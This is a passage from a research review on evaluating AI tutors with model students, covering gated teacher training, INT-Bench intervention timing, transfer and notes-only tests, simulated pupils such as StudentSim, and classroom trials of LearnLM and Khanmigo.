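A seventh kind of student has no preference, and messages to it need to pass only the first gate. The teacher isn't told which kind of student it has. If a gate blocks the teacher's message, the teacher gets a scripted reply that explains the problem, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. The student sees neither the blocked message nor the reply. The lesson lasts at most ten turns.

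The teacher, Qwen3-8B, was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward for a lesson was the student's solve rate over eight attempts after the lesson minus the student's solve rate over eight attempts without one. If the student got 3 of 8 attempts right without a lesson and 7 of 8 after it, the reward was 0.5. The teacher received this reward for messages that passed both gates and zero for blocked messages. As in PedagogicalRL, training compared eight lessons on the same problem, but it compared them turn by turn.

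One teacher trained only with uniform students, who had no preference, and another trained with a diverse mixture of four kinds (no preference, feedback on the attempt, subgoals and comparisons). The other three preferences appeared only in the test. Averaged over all seven kinds, students scored 48.6% with the untrained teacher, 52.0% with the teacher trained on uniform students, and 69.0% with the one trained on diverse students. Each figure has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points or less, and three training runs with diverse students averaged 68.9%. Students scored 52.7% with a teacher trained using PedagogicalRL, and 70.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much stronger at math and had no special training.

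### Passing the gates or teaching better?

The 20-point improvement could have two sources. The trained teacher may be better at finding out what each student wants, so that more of its messages pass, or the messages that pass may be more helpful. The paper's appendix lets readers compare these two explanations.

| Teacher | Solve rate, all students | Messages that pass | Gain after one accepted message | Accepted messages per lesson | Solve rate, students with no preference |
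|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 44.6% | 4.1 points | 2.6 | 53.2% |
| Trained on no preference | 52.0% | 32.9% | 10.6 points | 2.1 | 63.1% |
| Trained on subgoals only | 68.2% | 54.7% | 23.4 points | 1.3 | 78.7% |
| Trained on four kinds | 69.0% | 57.4% | 24.7 points | 1.4 | 76.2% |

Students with no preference provide the clearest evidence. Diverse training left the pass rate for them almost unchanged (83.0% before and 82.5% after), but their solve rate rose by 23 points. There was no preference to discover, so this rise must come from better instruction. The rise is slightly larger than the average across all seven kinds of student.

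If adaptation were the main source of the gain, students with preferences should have caught up with the others. Instead, they scored 5.4 points lower than students with no preference when the teacher was untrained, and 8.4 points lower when it was trained. The teacher may still have learned something about preferences, since the share of messages that passed for these students rose from 38% to 53%. The gap could widen anyway because a blocked message sets a student back more when accepted ones are more helpful. Results also varied widely by preference. Students who wanted feedback on their attempts did as well as those with no preference, at 78.2%. Students who wanted a single worked step improved by only 4 points, and messages to them passed less often than before training.

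A higher pass rate doesn't prove that a teacher adapts to its students either. The teacher trained only on students who wanted subgoals never had to tell one kind of student from another. Yet 82.0% of its messages passed the gate for feedback on attempts, up from 53.3% for the untrained teacher, and its overall result of 68.2% was within a point of the teacher trained on four kinds of students. Apparently, a teacher can achieve much of the gain with a single style that satisfies several preferences at once. Training on four kinds helped more with the three preferences that neither teacher had met, reaching 65.1% compared with 59.9% for training on subgoals alone.

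The training seems to have taught Qwen3-8B mainly to explain mathematics better to a weak model. This carried over to other students behind the same gates. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5% with the trained teacher and 37.5% with the untrained one, and Gemma 3 1B scored 21.7% and 14.3%. To measure adaptation directly, researchers could replace the scripted replies with those of a student that has a different preference, which should lower the pass rate of a teacher that adapts. This test would still be fairly easy, since the student's preference is explicit in the replies.

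### Giving the teacher a false description

Liu and Wu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Teaching the Harness*. Their student is an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer through a program that limits it to ten rounds of actions. The teacher studies the student's failures and, instead of talking to the student, writes short procedures that the program later adds to the student's instructions. A procedure is kept only if, on up to four trial tasks, the student succeeds more often with it than without it.

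One teacher also kept a description of the student, with guesses about why it failed, and tested those guesses with tasks of increasing size. For example, it found that Qwen3-8B could restock an inventory of two items but not of five, because the student checked the items one at a time and ran out of actions. The teacher then wrote a procedure that begins with a single query for all the stock. The student passed 92% of the inventory tasks with this teacher's procedures and 8% with none. It passed 0% with procedures from another teacher, which had no description of the student and advised checking each item.

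In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The student passed 75.0% of the tasks without lessons, 81.0% after lessons from a teacher without a description, and 86.5% after lessons from a teacher with one. The 5.4-point advantage from the description is uncertain, because it ranged from 0.8 to 10 points across four runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 12 points.

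Liu and Wu then gave the teacher a false description of the student that it couldn't revise. In two runs, the description said the student was one of the strongest models available and was hardly affected by the limit on actions. In the other two, it said the student was a tiny model that needed help with everything. The teacher still saw the real student's attempts. It wrote 48 procedures across the four runs, and none passed the trial. The student's final scores averaged 75.0% and 79.2%, about the same as without teaching.

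This shows that the teacher relied on the description even when it contradicted the attempts the teacher was given. It doesn't show how much an accurate description helps, because a false one can do harm that having none would not. The teacher wrote useful procedures even without a description. The false descriptions were also extreme, and a slightly wrong one might do little damage.

Swapping lessons between two real students is a milder test. Liu and Wu had the same teacher write one set of procedures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and another for Gemini 3.8 Flash, then tested both students with each set. The table shows each student's gain over working without procedures, when a fixed rule chose which procedures to show for each task.

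| Student | Procedures written for DeepSeek | Procedures written for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.5 points | 5.8 points |

This is a small crossed design with sets of lessons in place of teachers. The average gain was 6.7 points. The student effects were ±2.5 points, the lesson effects were ±1.7, and the interaction was ±3.3, the largest of the three. With two other ways of choosing procedures, the interaction was smaller (±1.9 and ±1.5), but each student still did better with its own set. The lessons dealt with a particular student's limits, such as how many actions it wastes on checking. Two students can differ in these limits even if the same explanation of a science question would help both.

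## Testing whether the gain carries over to new questions

Most of the gains described so far were measured by asking the student the same question again after a lesson about it. A teacher can raise the score on that question with help that is useless for any other. A transfer test therefore uses new questions that need the same skill. Researchers can make it stricter by hiding the teacher's messages or by putting other material between the lesson and the test.

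| Test | What the student can read | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | The lesson | The student can use help on the problem it was written for |
| Transfer test | The lesson | The lesson contains something reusable, and the student can apply it |
| Notes-only test | Only what the student itself wrote during the lesson | The student put something reusable into its own words |
| Delayed test | The lesson or stored notes, plus later material | The student can still use the lesson among other text |

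Because the student's weights stay fixed, none of these tests can show a lasting change. In its scoring, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) defines retention as zero for a model with no stored memory. A delay before the test also has no effect, because only other text can interfere with the lesson.

TeachBench comes close to a transfer test because its teacher never receives the exam question. Saha and colleagues also found gains on later questions that the teacher hadn't explained.

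### INT-Bench: choosing when to step in

INT-Bench measures both the immediate gain and transfer. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first attempts a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. Teo and colleagues then show this reasoning to a teacher model 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher, which has the reference solution, either waits or writes its one permitted message. If it writes the message, the researchers cut off the student's reasoning there, insert the message, and let the student continue to a new answer. In a second condition, the researchers show the teacher the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, and the teacher picks where it would have stepped in.

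The benchmark has 500 problems each in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Four teachers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2) handled every problem three times, for 18,000 episodes per condition.

Teachers that watched the reasoning unfold intervened more often than those that saw the full attempt (90% of the time, against 54%) and much earlier (18% of the way through on average, against 56%). GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B interrupted 98% and 100% of the attempts that would have succeeded, often after seeing a single piece of text. When the researchers enlarged the pieces to 300 characters in code debugging, GPT-5.2 intervened after 302 characters on average, so it was apparently reacting to the first piece it saw, whatever the length. Telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash interrupted less often, stopping 37% of all attempts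 in mathematics and 13% of those that would have succeeded.

The watching teachers had a net gain of 0.20 per intervention, with 25.5% of answers going from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. Fully informed teachers, which saw the full attempt, had a net gain of 0.30. Part of the difference comes from the mix of problems. Brain teasers, where watching teachers helped most (0.30, against 0.17 in code debugging), made up 55% of the fully informed teachers' scored interventions but only 35% of the watching teachers'. With the fully informed teachers' mix, the watching teachers would have scored about 0.23. The researchers also had to leave out 23% of the fully informed teachers' interventions, mostly because they couldn't find the words the teacher had quoted to mark its chosen point.

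*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) measures the effect of a teacher's intervention by simulating how the student continues from the same point in a tutoring dialogue with and without it. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in existing tutoring data brought no benefit or did harm.

### Making the student answer at once

In another condition of INT-Bench, the student reads the teacher's message and must give its final answer immediately. If the student does as well as when it can keep reasoning, the message probably contained most of the solution.

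On brain teasers, the net gain was 0.27 without further reasoning and 0.30 with it. In code debugging, the gain was higher without further reasoning (0.24 against 0.17), while in mathematics the student did worse without it. Teo and colleagues suggest that the teachers' messages often give the solution or make it easy to infer. The brain teasers are better evidence for this than code debugging, because a short answer leaves the student no room to reason as it writes. In code debugging the answer is presumably a corrected program, and the student can work through the problem while writing it.

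One of the puzzles shows a column of words in which BEETROOT turns into YOURSELF letter by letter. The solution is "be true to yourself", which is roughly how "beetroot to yourself" sounds. GPT-5.2 interrupted the student after 50 characters, told it to read the first and last words aloud, and spelled out the phrase they form. A human participant let the student finish its wrong explanation, then just told it to say the phrase out loud.

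### People as teachers

That participant was one of 50 people whom Teo and colleagues recruited online to act as teachers. Each was given six of 30 selected brain teasers and could see the solutions. Half of the teachers watched the reasoning unfold, and the other half read the full attempt first. The table compares the teachers with the four models on the same 30 puzzles.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
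| Stepped in while watching | 74% | 94% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% of the way | 24% of the way |
| Stepped in after the full attempt | 79% | 71% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 63% of the way | 57% of the way |
| Messages with all or nearly all of the solution, while watching | 35% | 59% |
| The same, after the full attempt | 21% | 61% |

People also responded to more than whether the student's answer was right. On the six puzzles the student solved alone, fully informed models never intervened, but people did 40% of the time. Four of their 12 messages praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step leading to it.

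Some of the difference in timing may come from the set-up. A person pressed one key to see more text but had to press another and type a message to interrupt, so reading on was easier than interrupting. A model had to answer yes or no after every 50 characters. The participants weren't expert teachers (28 of the 50 had no teaching experience), though those with experience behaved much like the rest. The comparison covers only what the teachers wrote and when. It includes no student scores after the human messages, so it can't show that the humans' later, vaguer help works better, either immediately or on new problems.

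### Three conditions for a new problem

For the transfer test, GPT-5.2 labelled each problem with a skill such as "modular arithmetic", grouped similar skills, wrote new problems for the same skill with a different surface, and checked their solutions. This produced 100 pairs of an old and a new problem in each domain. The student then tried the new problem under three conditions:

- with no context
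- after reading the earlier problem, its own unaided attempt and the verdict on it
- after reading the earlier problem, the teacher's message, its revised attempt and the verdict

The second condition is a material-only baseline. A related problem might help by itself, so only the difference between the second and third conditions measures the teacher's contribution. The table shows changes from the no-context score, in percentage points.

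| Domain | Earlier problem alone | Earlier problem with intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Code debugging | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Brain teasers | +3 | +4 | +1 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, and Teo and colleagues conclude that the interventions don't reliably help the student generalise. They plot 95% intervals for the scores but give none for the changes. The student's randomness alone could make a fifth of its answers differ between two conditions. The 95% margin for a change over 100 pairs would then be roughly 9 points, so a real gain of 5 points in mathematics could easily have gone unnoticed.

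The three domains are more informative together. Over 300 pairs, the average change after an intervention was −0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. An average transfer gain above 5 points is therefore unlikely, compared with an immediate gain of about 18 points over all problems. But only a quarter of the interventions had corrected a wrong answer, so most pairs may have had little improvement to carry over. Looking only at the pairs where the intervention worked would be a better test, but it would leave only about 20 or 25 pairs per domain.

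The two conditions with context also differ in their instructions, because only the prompt with the intervention tells the student to use the lessons from the previous problem. If this instruction has any effect, it probably favours the teachers, so it is unlikely to have hidden a benefit from teaching.

### Why the help might not have carried over

Teo and colleagues suggest that the teachers' help was too specific. Learning what BEETROOT sounds like doesn't help with the next riddle. But the student may also be poor at using earlier examples, or the new problems may not require the same skill.

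The new problems may not test the intended skill. The published prompt for the final check covers only whether the solution is correct, although the paper describes the check as covering the skill too. A label like "modular arithmetic" also names a topic, and two problems on one topic can need different methods. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) trained models on problems that shared either the topic or the solution approach with the test problems, and found that the approach mattered more. It also cites earlier work by Didolkar and colleagues in which the model only read the examples instead of training on them, and examples matched by skill again helped more than examples matched by topic.

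DICE-Bench, the collection that accompanies *DICE*, is another attempt to control the variants. It has 10,273 sets of three problems (an easier version, the original and a harder version), whose solutions average 2.2, 3.1 and 3.6 steps. Pal and colleagues built it to test whether mastering an easy problem prepares a student for a harder one. But the step counts don't establish that all three versions need the same skill. Because the versions differ in difficulty, each also needs its own baseline score from an untaught student.

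*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can apply what they learn in context to a new problem when the old and new problems are known to need the same computation. The models were given mathematical programming tasks in which the taught example and the test differed only in their inputs. After trying the example, each model received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 new inputs with the explanation and code, and 6% with the answer alone. All seven models did better with the explanation and code, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

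These gaps partly reflect timeouts, which counted as wrong answers. On the tasks that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition (23, judging by the percentages), it scored 56.5% with no example, 73.9% after the answer alone and 95.7% after the full explanation. The explanation also included a program that the model could rerun with new inputs, so the task required much less than recognising a shared idea in an unfamiliar problem. Still, the result fits the view that INT-Bench's teachers gave the wrong kind of help, because a message that mostly gives the solution resembles the answer-only condition.

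The results of a second part of AhaBench are closer to those of INT-Bench. In this part, a model questions a host to uncover the explanation behind a strange story. It works through seven stories and can read the solutions to earlier ones as it goes. The hints get shorter with each story, and the last story has none. With hints, the five models scored 39 to 57 points higher (out of 100) than on the same stories without hints or access to earlier ones. On the last story, the earlier solutions alone changed scores by −4 to +13 points, and the interval excluded zero only for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.6 points (interval 7.4 to 20.0).

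Written instructions can also carry over if they are written for reuse. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), sets of instructions developed with one student model helped a different student on test tasks in all 18 combinations tried, by 2.9 to 50 points. But such instructions don't always help. *OpenSkill* (2026) compared three methods for having a strong model, Opus 4.6, write instructions for four weaker models. The weaker models did worse with instructions from one of the methods, AutoSkill, than with none.

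INT-Bench could distinguish between its rival explanations by adding a condition in which the student reads a correct, carefully explained solution to the earlier problem. If the student's score on the new problem rose, the student could use context and the two problems had something in common, so the earlier lack of improvement would be due to the teachers' messages. If the score didn't rise, repeating the test with a stronger student could show whether the problems have too little in common.

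### Hiding the teacher's messages

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) ran a notes-only test in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, discusses a mathematics problem with a teacher. The researchers then replace each of the teacher's messages with "(hidden)", so the student can read only its own messages when it makes 16 attempts at a new problem.

The new problems here are close copies of the originals. In one pair, the first problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the second asks for the same sum for 34,034. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems, and the researchers kept one only if the same model, starting afresh, reached the stated answer. They also rejected new problems whose difficulty for the student differed too much from the original's. Without teaching, the student solved about 28% of both the original and the new problems.

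The table gives normalized gains on 494 problems. EDUARDO-27B is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the researchers trained with this test as its reward. TutorRL-7B is a tutor from the earlier PedagogicalRL project.

| Teacher | Gain on the tutored problem | Gain on the new problem (95% interval) | Dialogues that hand over the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.46 | 0.29 (0.25–0.32) | 9% |
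| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 (0.21–0.28) | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.44 | 0.22 (0.18–0.25) | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.21 (0.18–0.25) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) | 93% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 (0.10–0.17) | 83% |

Half or more of the gain carried over to the new problem. This makes it less likely that small students can't use an earlier conversation, although Llama is a different model from INT-Bench's student and the problems here are much more alike than INT-Bench's.

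It's unclear how much of this gain the teachers caused. Two teachers that nearly always gave away the solution still scored 0.13 and 0.14 when all their messages were hidden, and Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Their test can't show how much, because it lacks INT-Bench's middle condition, in which the student works on the earlier problem alone. The scoring also divides gains by the headroom but leaves losses as they are, so random variation alone would produce an average gain of a few hundredths.

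The test also fails to distinguish tutors that teach from tutors that give away solutions. A smaller tutor trained without any penalty for giving away solutions did so in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% with the penalty, but the gain on new problems hardly changed (0.23 compared with 0.25). Hiding the teacher's messages doesn't always remove their content either. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the teacher's words ended up in the student's notes.

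But notes in the student's own words may work better. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023) gave student models worked examples with explanations written by various models and by people, then tested them on new questions. The students generally did best with explanations they had written themselves.

### Testing after other material

Delayed tests are even less common. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only one measured transfer or delayed recall. Some work with simulated learners includes forgetting, but only by assuming it. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) uses an exponential decay formula to calculate how much of each concept a learner retains, and *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) lists in the prompt which skills the student model should lack. Neither approach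 can show how long a lesson stays useful.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, although it has no teacher. It keeps the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed and attaches one of eight memory systems, which store past tasks as records, notes or reusable procedures. In each sequence, the model attempts a probe task, then five tasks chosen because they help with the probe, then the probe again. It then works through 100 other tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. The probe is never stored in memory, so any change in the model's score on it should come from the other tasks.

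Later probe scores depended on the tasks that came in between. In a test on programming problems with a memory system called HippoRAG-v2, when most of the later tasks were harmful, the later scores averaged 7 points above the first score but 10 points below the score just after the five helpful tasks. When most of the later tasks were helpful, they averaged about 5 points above both of those scores.

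However, the two sets of sequences already differed before the later tasks began. By the same figures, the five helpful tasks had raised the probe score by about 17 points in the harmful sequences but had not raised it in the others, so scores in the harmful sequences had further to fall. Yang and colleagues report forgetting as the average fall in score, counting every rise as zero, so chance variation also appears as forgetting.

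A teacher-student evaluation could use the same layout. The student would get a lesson on one topic, then lessons on unrelated topics, and then a new question on the first topic. A baseline student would get the same sequence, but with another unrelated lesson in place of the first, so that both students read about the same amount of text.

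## What results with model students say about human learners

Some uses of a teacher-student evaluation don't involve people, such as choosing a model to write instructions for other models. But companies also build tutors for people, and anyone who uses results with model students to pick a tutor for a school has to assume that a teacher that raises a model's score will also raise a person's. Choosing between tutors requires only the weaker assumption that they would rank in the same order with people as with model students. The rankings can differ even when every tutor helps both kinds of student.

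Teacher-student evaluations offer little evidence on whether results with model students apply to human learners, because people have mostly taken part as raters, as in EducationQ, or as teachers, as in INT-Bench. The evidence comes from studies that compare simulated students with real ones and from trials with human students.

### How model students differ from people

A model student has usually seen the material before. In TeachBench, a bare list of topics produced more than half the gain in mathematics that the best teacher did, but it would do little for a pupil who had never studied those topics. Telling a model to "use the substitution rule" may help it as much as explaining the rule from the beginning, whereas a pupil who doesn't know the rule needs the explanation.

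Model students also do what the tutor tells them. They answer every question and follow nearly every hint, and Sherpa's students kept solving the problem even when instructed to complain and stop. Human students often ignore a tutor. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee, described below, the median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

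A model student doesn't get tired or bored, so it reads every message in full, however long. Suppose tutor A writes long explanations that raise the chance of solving the next problem by 20 percentage points for anyone who works through them, while tutor B's short ones raise it by 12. With a model student, A scores 8 points higher than B. But if human pupils work through A's explanations 40% of the time and B's 80% of the time, their average gains are 8 points with A and 9.6 with B, so B ranks higher.

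Forgetting could also change the order. The lesson stays in the model's context during the test, so a clear statement of the method works as well as one the student would remember next month. Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which success during practice and durable learning didn't always go together.

Some of these differences cause tests with model students to underestimate a teacher. For example, a tutor that notices frustration and calms the pupil down scores no higher for it when the student can't give up. It's therefore hard to predict whether gains with people would be larger or smaller, and the effect on the ranking depends on which tutors are compared.

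### Simulated pupils and real ones

TeachBench uses an ordinary language model as the student and does not try to make it resemble a child. Other researchers instruct or train the student model to behave like a real learner, which could remove some of the differences between it and human learners. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

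They used about 1,900 online conversations between trained human tutors and middle school pupils on Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Each conversation is about one multiple-choice problem. The researchers gave a simulated student a real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with what the pupil actually wrote. They used seven measures:

- whether both messages do the same kind of thing, such as giving an answer or asking for information
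- whether both are right or both wrong
- whether the simulated student makes the same error, if the pupil made one
- whether the two messages imply a similar change in what the pupil knows, as estimated by another model
- how close the messages are in meaning
- how many words they share
- how well the simulated message leads into the tutor's real reply

The table gives the results on four of the measures for the main methods. All scores run from 0 to 1.

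| Method | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a pupil | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real messages | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| The same, then trained on the measures themselves | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

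The trained Llama models came closest to real pupils on most measures, although they are far smaller than GPT-4.1. The prompted models did slightly better at matching right and wrong answers, mainly because they nearly always answered correctly and so did most pupils. Giving GPT-4.1 a summary of the whole conversation, including the part it had to predict, improved its results on errors, but it still did worse than the trained models on the other two measures in the table.

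The prompt in the first row is nearly the same as the student prompt Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used in PedagogicalRL, so the result is directly relevant to that design, although their student was Llama 3.1 8B. Real pupils wrote about 4 words per message on average, while the student in EducationQ wrote 260 tokens. When a tutor asked one pupil whether they were happy to enter their answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option it would choose.

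The low scores for errors are hard to judge because nobody knows how high a perfect simulation could score. Pupils are partly unpredictable, and a second real pupil in the same position would often make a different mistake. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics also judged a sample of the messages, and their ratings mostly put the methods in the same order.

A larger limitation is that the test mainly measures imitation, or whether a simulated student writes what a pupil would write next. Only the estimate of changing knowledge relates to learning. A simulated student could rank tutors correctly without matching a pupil's wording, or match the wording and still learn from the wrong tutors.

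Simulated learners had a validity problem before language models were used to create them. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of research from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies with simulated learners reported no formal validation.

### StudentSim: one simulator for each learner

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, tested how simulated students respond to teaching as well as how closely they imitate real learners. The researchers built a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. A single learner provides too little data to train a model, so they first trained Qwen3-4B on the pooled records of 100 or 200 other learners, depending on the subject. They then trained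 a copy further on each individual's records.

The simulator gets two scores, fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity measures how well it reproduces what the learner did without help, for example how often it picks the same chess move. Responsiveness measures how often it gives the correct answer after seeing a mistake the learner really made and a tutor's guidance about it.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 told to act as the learner | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
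|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The chess simulators imitated their players impressively well. In one position where three players had made three different moves, the simulators reproduced all three. The lead in mathematics is under 3 points on about 1,000 answers, so it may be partly luck.

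Responsiveness is harder to interpret because it is scored against the correct answer, not against what the learner did after the guidance. A simulator that accepted every correction would score 1.0, but real learners don't accept every correction. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so there was no real reaction to compare with. If real players find the right move half the time after such a hint, a simulator that finds it 91% of the time is less realistic than one that finds it 60% of the time. A score of 91% also means that a better tutor could raise the chess simulators' score on these positions by at most 9 points.

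Yang, Wang and colleagues made this choice because they want to use the simulator's improvement to train tutors, and a student that ignores guidance gives a tutor nothing to learn from. They tried this in chess, using the simulator trained on pooled records. Eight competitive players rated the resulting tutor's messages against those of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and a tutor without this training. The players found no misleading factual error in 67 of 74 ratings of the StudentSim tutor's messages, compared with 53 of 74 for the GPT-5.4 tutor and 56 of 74 for the untrained one.

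A better simulated student may not explain the result, because the StudentSim reward also penalised false descriptions of the board and rewarded a chosen teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 reward did neither. The raters scored accuracy and fit to a Socratic-leaning student, which are close to what those additions rewarded. The study also didn't measure whether anyone learned chess from these tutors, so it is another rating of messages. The simulators don't model how people retain or forget what they learn, which the researchers leave for later work. According to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, Microsoft presents StudentSim as a cheap early signal before tests with real students.

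### How often researchers measure learning in people

Real students rarely follow. Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies of tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies | Studies with at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| A component or single response works | 12 | 88 |
| The teaching messages are of good quality | 49 | 76 |
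| The tutor changes a later task result or the interaction | 17 | 27 |
| People learn more | 9 | 10 |
| People transfer the learning or retain it after a delay | 1 | 1 |

By a looser count, 34 of the 88 studies (38.6%) report some outcome for a learner, who may be simulated, or for a task. Adak and colleagues point out that the low counts aren't failure rates, since a paper about a better grader of tutors' messages doesn't claim that anyone learned anything. The levels also don't measure how well the researchers carried out a study.

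Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies of AI in education that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous review eight months earlier. Five of the new studies tested AI for students in American schools. The earlier review had found no such studies.

### What recent trials found

The clearest positive result for a conversational tutor comes from Eedi's trial of Google's LearnLM, summarised in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. It randomly assigned each tutoring session to a chat with a human tutor, a chat with LearnLM or prewritten hints. Pupils succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics after LearnLM tutoring, compared with 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the prewritten hints.

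These figures are more informative than most because they measure success on new material. But human tutors checked LearnLM's messages and approved 76.4% of them with little or no editing, so LearnLM's 66% success rate partly reflects the tutors' work on the rest. Its lead over human tutors is also small for a trial of this size.

Eedi offers a tentative explanation. LearnLM was instructed to ask pupils to reflect on where they had gone wrong, while the experienced human tutors tended to find and fix the misconception as fast as they could. If that is right, evaluations that reward a quick correction on the same question will tend to favour the wrong tutors. A trial could test this by comparing a version of LearnLM that asks for reflection with one that corrects at once.

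The largest of these trials is less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. During daily remedial mathematics sessions, randomly chosen students used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach rather than give answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The estimated gain for a student who took an active part all year was 0.14 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 56th percentile.

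Khan Academy points out that the control group also used educational software, so the 0.14 may be the benefit over other programs rather than over no software. This is a fair point, though it comes from the product's maker, and it doesn't show that the tutor itself helped. The gains resemble those from Khan Academy's exercises alone, and *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports no extra benefit from access to Khanmigo. As in the material-only baseline, students can learn from the material without a tutor, and here the material seems to account for nearly all of the gain.

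The main obstacle was that students hardly talked to the tutor. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Any evaluation with a model student would have missed this, because the model always replies. The problem extends beyond mathematics. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes trials in which 355 children in grades 1 to 5 used an AI reading tutor, either independently or with a human tutor's support. The trials suggest that getting children to use such programs is much harder than schools assume.

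Some direct comparisons have favoured AI teaching and others have favoured human teachers. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a study in which AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the AI tool had trouble giving pupils high-quality feedback, and that the researchers think evidence for AI tutors is lacking.

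Another Cambridge experiment shows how much the results depend on what researchers measure. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes an experiment in which students at one English sixth form college worked on eight mathematics questions chosen to be harder than their course required. The researchers randomly assigned each student to get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo, or the internet. The teacher and the AI gave hints but not answers.

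Xinhua (2026) reported the results, which include answers from 149 students. Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor rated their own effort in the second half of the task higher than students with a teacher did. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the internet group. The students had help from a teacher, the AI tutor or the internet while they solved the problems, so the scores measure assisted performance, as the same-question test does for a model student. They don't measure how well the students could solve such problems alone the next day.

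A tutor can also do harm. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. One found tentative evidence that a little math practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach people, but that the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured, how much learners engage, what the tutor is compared with and when learning is measured. In an evaluation with a model student, the student is always fully engaged and is usually tested immediately. The trials also use different tutors, age groups and tests, so their effects can't be combined into a ranking of tutors to compare with a ranking based on model students.

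### Replaying moments from real lessons

A compromise is to keep the real pupil's words but have a model take over from the human tutor. *TutorMoments-Preview*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for 520 moments in real mathematics tutoring sessions.

Experienced teachers read transcripts and picked out moments when the tutor faced a choice. In half of them, most of the teachers thought the pupil needed scaffolding, or help that makes the problem more accessible. In the other half, most thought the tutor should push for rigour by asking the pupil to think harder. A model takes over as tutor at each of these moments, and its score is the share of them in which it does what most of the teachers wanted without helping too much.

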